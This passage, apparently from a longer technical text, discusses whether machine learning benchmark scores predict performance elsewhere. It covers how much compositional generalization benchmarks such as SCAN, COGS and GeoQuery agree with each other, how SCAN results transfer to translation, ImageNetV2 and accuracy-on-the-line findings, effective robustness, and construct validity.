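Of the WildASR tests, the one using speech that switches between two languages comes closest to testing new combinations. A system may handle each language well and still fail when both occur in one sentence. Nova 2 had an error rate of 6.5% on clean read Korean and 56.4% on Korean mixed with English. Gemini 3 Pro had 3.8% and 9.4%. The clean and mixed sets used different recordings, so the mixture may not be the only cause. Tay and colleagues point out that many recognisers first identify the language of a recording and then write everything in that language. This would produce such errors, because the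 recogniser may spell English words as similar-sounding Korean ones or leave them out.

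## Whether success on one benchmark carries over to others

SCAN commands have no practical use, so a SCAN score matters only as a sign of how a model will do elsewhere. It might predict scores on other tests of composition, or performance on a real task such as translation. A similar question for image classifiers is whether accuracy on familiar pictures predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In WildASR, speech recognition systems that handled one difficult condition often failed in another, which is a reason for caution.

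### How closely tests of composition agree

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes compared six models on SCAN, COGS and two datasets of questions written by people, GeoQuery and Spider. GeoQuery covers American geography and Spider covers databases on many subjects, and in both the model has to translate each question into a database query. T5 and BART were pretrained, while the other four models started from random weights: two LSTMs (one reading in both directions), a Transformer, and Neural-BTG, which has a built-in parser. The four datasets had 18 splits in total, including random ones.

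If the compositional splits all measure the same ability, the models should finish in much the same order on each. The researchers measured this with concurrence, the correlation between the results that two splits give for the same models. They used Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the models. It takes every pair of models and checks whether the same one does better on both splits:

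τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and unrelated rankings average 0. The table gives the models' average accuracy on two splits, both designed for high compound divergence.

| Model | SCAN, first MCD split | GeoQuery, high-divergence split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | 24.6% | 54.1% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 12.2% | 37.1% |
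| One-directional LSTM | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| Neural-BTG | 1.8% | 36.9% |
| Transformer | 1.1% | 37.9% |
| BART | 0.4% | 48.2% |

T5 ranks first on both the SCAN and GeoQuery splits, but BART ranks last on SCAN and second on GeoQuery. Of the 15 pairs of models, seven are in the same order on both splits and eight are in the opposite order, so Kendall's τ is (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07.

With so few models, τ is a coarse measure. Swapping two neighbours in one ranking changes it by 2/15, or about 0.13, and chance could easily reorder the four models that are within about two points of each other on GeoQuery. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues also compared each split with itself, using training runs with different random seeds. The average concurrence was 0.76 between a split and itself, and 0.22 between different splits. A value of 0.22 means that about nine of the 15 pairs of models were in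 the same order, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached a concurrence of 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. Two random orderings of six models agree that well about 3% of the time, so about four of the 153 pairs would reach the threshold by chance. Five of the ten pairs combined a compositional split with an ordinary one. For example, the ranking on GeoQuery's standard split closely matched the ranking on Spider's high-divergence split (0.83).

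With only six models, no single value is reliable. The low average is stronger evidence, although choosing different models could change it.

### Why the rankings differ

Results may differ across benchmarks partly because artificial languages and ordinary questions make different demands. Concurrence averaged 0.54 between two splits of human-written data, 0.22 between two splits of synthetic data, and 0.19 between a human-written split and a synthetic one.

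But the human-written datasets may rank models similarly mainly because pretraining on English helps with both. T5 came first and BART second on every GeoQuery split. If two datasets had the same top two models and ranked the other four at random, τ would average 0.6. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because BART came last on two of Spider's four splits.

Another possibility is that the splits test different kinds of composition. In that case, splits made by the same method should agree even when the data differ. But their average concurrence was only 0.32, slightly less than the 0.38 for different kinds of split of the same dataset. The length splits agreed even less, averaging 0.16. Between SCAN and GeoQuery the value was −0.09, so the ability to produce longer outputs on one did not predict the same ability on the other. This is less surprising because SCAN's length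 split mostly tests one missing combination, "around" with "thrice".

Even the choice of words affects whether results carry over. Replacing words in SCAN's "turn left" split with invented strings gave a concurrence of only 0.23 to 0.29 between the original and altered versions. Some of the disagreement is noise, since several models' scores on that split vary by more than ten points between runs. The same change to COGS gave a concurrence of about 0.6.

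### SCAN designs on CFQ

Furrer and colleagues had already tested whether a design that does well on SCAN also does well on CFQ, which was not one of the four datasets. They chose primitive substitution, which had scored 98.8% on SCAN's jump split. It scored 7.1% on CFQ's MCD splits, less than half the score of an ordinary LSTM with attention (14.9%) or a Transformer (17.8%). The LSTM also beat it on SCAN's MCD splits, 6.1% to 2.0%.

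The design did worse on CFQ than networks without it. Swapping one word for another solves few CFQ questions, which would explain a lack of benefit but not a worse result. Furrer and colleagues suspect that the design's mechanism does harm when the combinations change. Adapting the network to CFQ may also have hurt. It can only produce an output symbol by pointing to a word in the input, so the researchers had to put extra symbols in front of every question to stand for the parts of a query that match no word.

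A neural shuffle-exchange network, a design that had done well on algorithmic tasks, scored 98.3% on a random split of SCAN but 0% on the jump, length and five other hand-made splits. Its best score on a random split of CFQ was only 56.6%, so its 2.8% on the MCD splits reflects difficulty with the task itself as well as with new combinations.

Improvements made for general purposes carried over somewhat better. The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automatic search on English-to-German translation, scored 20.8% on CFQ's MCD splits, three points more than the standard Transformer. Pretraining raised the smallest T5's score from 21.4% to 28.0% on the MCD splits and from 1.4% to 84.1% on SCAN's jump split. But it lowered the score on SCAN's length split from 19.4% to 10.9%, and the gains on CFQ were limited to lengths that had occurred in training.

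Two later systems, LeAR and dynamic least-to-most prompting, each scored above 90% on both CFQ and COGS, though both relied on material researchers prepared by hand. These results show that one general approach can work on both benchmarks, but they do not show that a system tuned for one will do well on the other without changes.

### From SCAN to translation

Ordinary Transformers translate well despite failing SCAN's jump split, so it is unclear whether the missing skill is useful at all. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, modified a Transformer to do better on SCAN and then trained it to translate.

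The researchers took their ideas from the convolutional network that had scored 69.2% on the jump split, which uses only nearby words and can control how much of each layer's result to pass on. They gave each Transformer layer a similar control, a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales the output of attention. They also let the Transformer learn how much attention to give to words at each distance. The two changes raised its score on the jump split from 3.4% to 43.0%. Both figures are for the settings that did best on the test, so they are somewhat optimistic.

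The effect on translation depended on the amount of data. On a standard German-to-English dataset, the BLEU score was 34.64 before the changes and 34.66 after. On much smaller datasets for translating between English and Nepali or Sinhala, the score rose in all four directions. The largest gain was 13.1%, for English to Nepali, but this was from 4.43 to 5.01, and both scores are very poor.

The researchers also made a translation test that resembles the jump split. Some French adjectives usually come before the noun ("nouvelle réponse", new response) and others after it ("réponse spécifique", specific response). In training, "response" appeared with only one adjective, "specific", although "new" appeared with many other nouns. The test sentences used "new response". The full test covered eight such nouns in 659 sentences from European Parliament proceedings.

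The share of translations with both the right noun and the right adjective rose from 64% to 73%, a relative gain of 14%. The ordinary Transformer often failed to produce the new combination. For "a good solution", it wrote "solution adéquate" instead of "bonne solution", because in training "solution" had always come before its adjective. The measure therefore counts some reasonable translations, like this one, as errors. The BLEU score rose by only 1.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

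These results show that one modification helped with both SCAN and some kinds of translation, but they are weaker evidence that the skill SCAN tests caused the improvement in translation. A version that could attend only to words within a fixed distance scored 33.6% on the jump split, ten times the ordinary Transformer's score, but translated worse in all four low-data directions. Chaabouni and colleagues had focused on the other version because it was the only one that did not lose accuracy on German. A developer who used only the SCAN score could have picked a design that made translation worse.

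### Artificial commands and human questions

SCAN leaves out the many ways people can ask for the same thing. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Peter Shaw and colleagues at Google tested whether methods that do well on SCAN can handle this variety. On SCAN's length split, primitive substitution scored 20.3% and the base version of T5 scored 14.4%. On a length split of GeoQuery, primitive substitution scored only 9.3%, while T5 scored 39.1%. Syntactic attention, which had scored 91.0% on SCAN's jump split, scored 0.0% on GeoQuery's high-divergence split.

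Part of T5's advantage is unrelated to composition. On GeoQuery's standard split, T5 scored 92.9% and primitive substitution scored 62.1%. T5 had already learned many English words and phrases before training on the 440 or so questions in each of the new splits, and the primitive substitution network had not.

Shaw and colleagues then built a system called NQG that learns a grammar from the examples. It works as follows:

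1. It starts with one rule for every training example, which pairs the whole input with the whole output.
2. It looks for a more general rule that makes some of the existing ones unnecessary. On SCAN, one such rule turns "[phrase] thrice" into the phrase's actions written three times.
3. It adds the rule if this shortens the total description. That total is the size of the grammar plus the information needed to pick out the right answers from those the grammar allows.
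4. It stops when no new rule makes the description shorter. A neural network then learns to choose between the different ways the grammar can analyse a sentence.

NQG scored 100% on the jump, "turn left", length and MCD splits of SCAN. It scored 41.1% on GeoQuery's high-divergence split and 1.3% on a random split of Spider.

The low scores came mostly from questions that NQG could not analyse at all. On the GeoQuery split, it answered 43.7% of the questions, and 94.1% of those answers were right. A rule applies only if the wording matches exactly, so a new phrasing can leave NQG with no answer. In Spider's query language, SQL, the meaning of one phrase is often spread over several parts of the query, and NQG found few useful rules.

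The researchers therefore combined the two systems, using NQG's answer when it had one and T5's otherwise. This raised the score on GeoQuery's length split from T5's 39.1% to 52.2%, but on the high-divergence split only from 54.3% to 56.6%. On Spider it made no real difference. The grammar-based approach that solved SCAN was useful on real questions when the grammar could analyse them, but the SCAN results gave no indication of how rarely that would happen.

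### A second test set for ImageNet

For image classifiers, researchers have much more evidence about whether one score predicts another. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the process used to create the original. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid workers to check the labels using the same instructions, and selected 10,000 pictures.

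Every classifier did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. Yet the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a simple formula predicted most of the new scores:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

ResNet-152, for example, scored 78.3% on the original pictures. The formula gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and its actual score was 67.0%.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Predicted | Actual |
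| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% |

The drop doesn't seem to come from years of tuning on the same test pictures, which would have inflated the original scores. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers could learn from many earlier results. They tended to lose slightly less, which is why the slope is above 1. Chance can't explain the drop either, since a set of 10,000 pictures gives an accuracy to within about one point.

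Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest pictures they had collected, the classifiers nearly regained their original scores. Small differences in how people choose the pictures can therefore change scores as much as about five years of progress in classifier design, although they barely affect how the classifiers rank.

### Accuracy on the line

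Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on a different kind of data. The points usually fell close to a line when they plotted both accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The stretching makes sense because an increase from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while an increase from 50% to 51% barely reduces them.

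On satellite images taken some years after the training images, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in accuracy. On a remade version of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it accounted for 99.7%. Models trained for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved along the line instead of rising above it.

A simple mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift brings the clouds closer together and also pushes them in some random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given boundary, so the push hardly affects the classifier. What remains affects every classifier in the same proportion:

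probit(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × probit(old accuracy)

Here α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, and γ is the factor by which their spread changes. If the distance shrinks to 70% of its original value and the spread stays the same, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%, or from 99% to about 95%.

The same model also predicts failures when the shift changes the shape of the clouds, because such a shift affects some classifiers more than others. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was only 0.44 with ordinary random noise, which changes the shape, but 0.93 with noise that varied in the same way as the pictures.

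### Effective robustness

A line of this kind lets researchers separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two classifiers. The first scores 80% on the usual test and 75% after a shift, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate after the shift, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five.

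Their measure, effective robustness, is the distance above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

If the shift were the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the formula above would predict 68.6% for the first classifier and 79.7% for the second. The first would have an effective robustness of 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points, and the second 76 − 79.7 = −3.7. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a stretched scale, so their own calculation would give slightly different numbers.)

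"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. On unaltered photographs from new sources, most methods for making classifiers robust did not raise accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but it helped only a little. On the four sets of pictures gathered separately from ImageNet, the best models trained this way were only one or two percentage points more accurate than predicted, and one network trained on 300 million pictures was slightly less accurate than predicted.

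A classifier above the line isn't necessarily useful. The networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels were on average 6.7 points above the line when tested on neighbouring frames of a video. But the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on these frames than the same network without that training. Their accuracy fell less under the shift mainly because it was lower to begin with.

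Taori and colleagues also compared artificial changes, such as added noise or blur, with natural ones. Robustness to the artificial changes predicted robustness on real photographs from a new source weakly at best, so a better score on ImageNet-C was little reason to expect a better score on ObjectNet. The finding covers classifiers up to 2020, but SCAN has a similar problem. An artificial test changes the inputs in a precisely defined way, and a method can exploit that precision without improving results elsewhere.

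### When the line bends or reverses

The way researchers choose test pictures can make the relationship between accuracy on two benchmarks nonlinear. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate classifiers, ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

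In other cases, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data are not linearly related. Camelyon17 tests whether a model can find breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

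A good fit is also of limited use for choosing between two similar models, since R² is high partly because the models range from very poor to very good. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 ResNets had nearly identical scores on ImageNet, but their accuracy on pixelated pictures varied by several points. The line can be used to predict that a model with 80% accuracy will probably beat one with 60% after a shift, but not which of two models with 76% will be more accurate.

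Pretraining makes the prediction even harder. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs, pretrained networks that were trained further stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch, but on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras they followed a different line. As with ImageNet-C and pictures from the web, pretraining may simply have made the test more familiar.

The relationship can reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained over 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer. They also gave many of the photographs wrong labels. Among networks that memorized all the wrong labels, those that did better on familiar data did worse on new data.

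To memorize a wrong label, a network has to use details that distinguish that picture from similar ones but have nothing to do with its class. Each detail may have a small influence, and together they may matter little on familiar pictures, but a shift in the data can change many of them at once. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 2, where any score above 0 means the right class. If 100 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.05, and the shift moves each by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 to −0.5, and the answer becomes wrong.

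More data can make this worse, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the researchers' simulation, accuracy on familiar data rose as the training set grew, but accuracy after the shift fell.

The researchers introduced label noise with a probability of 0.5, far more than a carefully checked dataset would have. Without the wrong labels, the two accuracies rose together, despite the misleading clue. They also rose together, though less closely, when networks did not memorize every label. The experiment therefore shows that the usual relationship can reverse, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

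### Ordinary accuracy and new combinations

Sun and colleagues' results on composition show a different problem with using ordinary accuracy as a guide. On COGS, five of the six models scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on new sentences from the training distribution, but between 14.8% and 82.9% on new combinations. Their average scores happened to be in the same order on both tests, but differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to predict gaps of tens of points.

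On SCAN, accuracy on the random split was an uninformative and even misleading guide to compositional generalization. T5 scored 94.9% on that split, lower than four of the other models, but it had the highest average on the jump split and on all three MCD splits. GeoQuery is harder even on its standard split, where the models ranged from 74.0% to 92.5%, and models that did better on that split usually did better on the high-divergence split too. Human-written questions leave room for standard accuracy to vary, whereas an artificial language with no exceptions lets almost every network score near 100% on a standard split.

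### Construct validity

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test something they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Two signs of validity are that its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same property and agree less with scores on tests of different properties. If scores on a reasoning test closely match scores on vocabulary tests, it might really be testing vocabulary. Scores should also be reliable, so that repeating the test gives a similar result.

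Compositional benchmarks do poorly by these standards. A split's average concurrence with itself was 0.76, so the ranking is only moderately reliable. The choice of dataset affected the ranking slightly more than the method of splitting did, whereas the same method should give similar rankings on different datasets if it determines which kind of composition a test measures. Several of the closest matches were with random splits, which are not supposed to test new combinations.

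Moisio and colleagues also read these results as a sign of poor construct validity. They point out that no dataset can test composition alone, because any test needs particular words, structures and a notation for the answers. They recommend finding out how these choices affect the score and then controlling for them. For example, a low score on SCAN's jump split partly reflects how few different verbs it contains.

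Better evidence would need many more than six models, each trained several times. Researchers could then borrow the idea of effective robustness by fitting a line that predicts a model's compositional score from its ordinary score, and checking whether models above the line on one dataset are also above it on others. This would distinguish an ability to handle new combinations from general skill at the task. Researchers would need to analyze pretrained models separately, because their advantage on English questions can look like an ability to compose.

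SCAN scores would also have to predict performance on practical tasks such as translation. Researchers could test this by recording the SCAN scores of several model designs and using those scores to predict which design will best translate unfamiliar phrases, before training any of them to translate. Chaabouni and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but they singled out one design after seeing how well each translated German.
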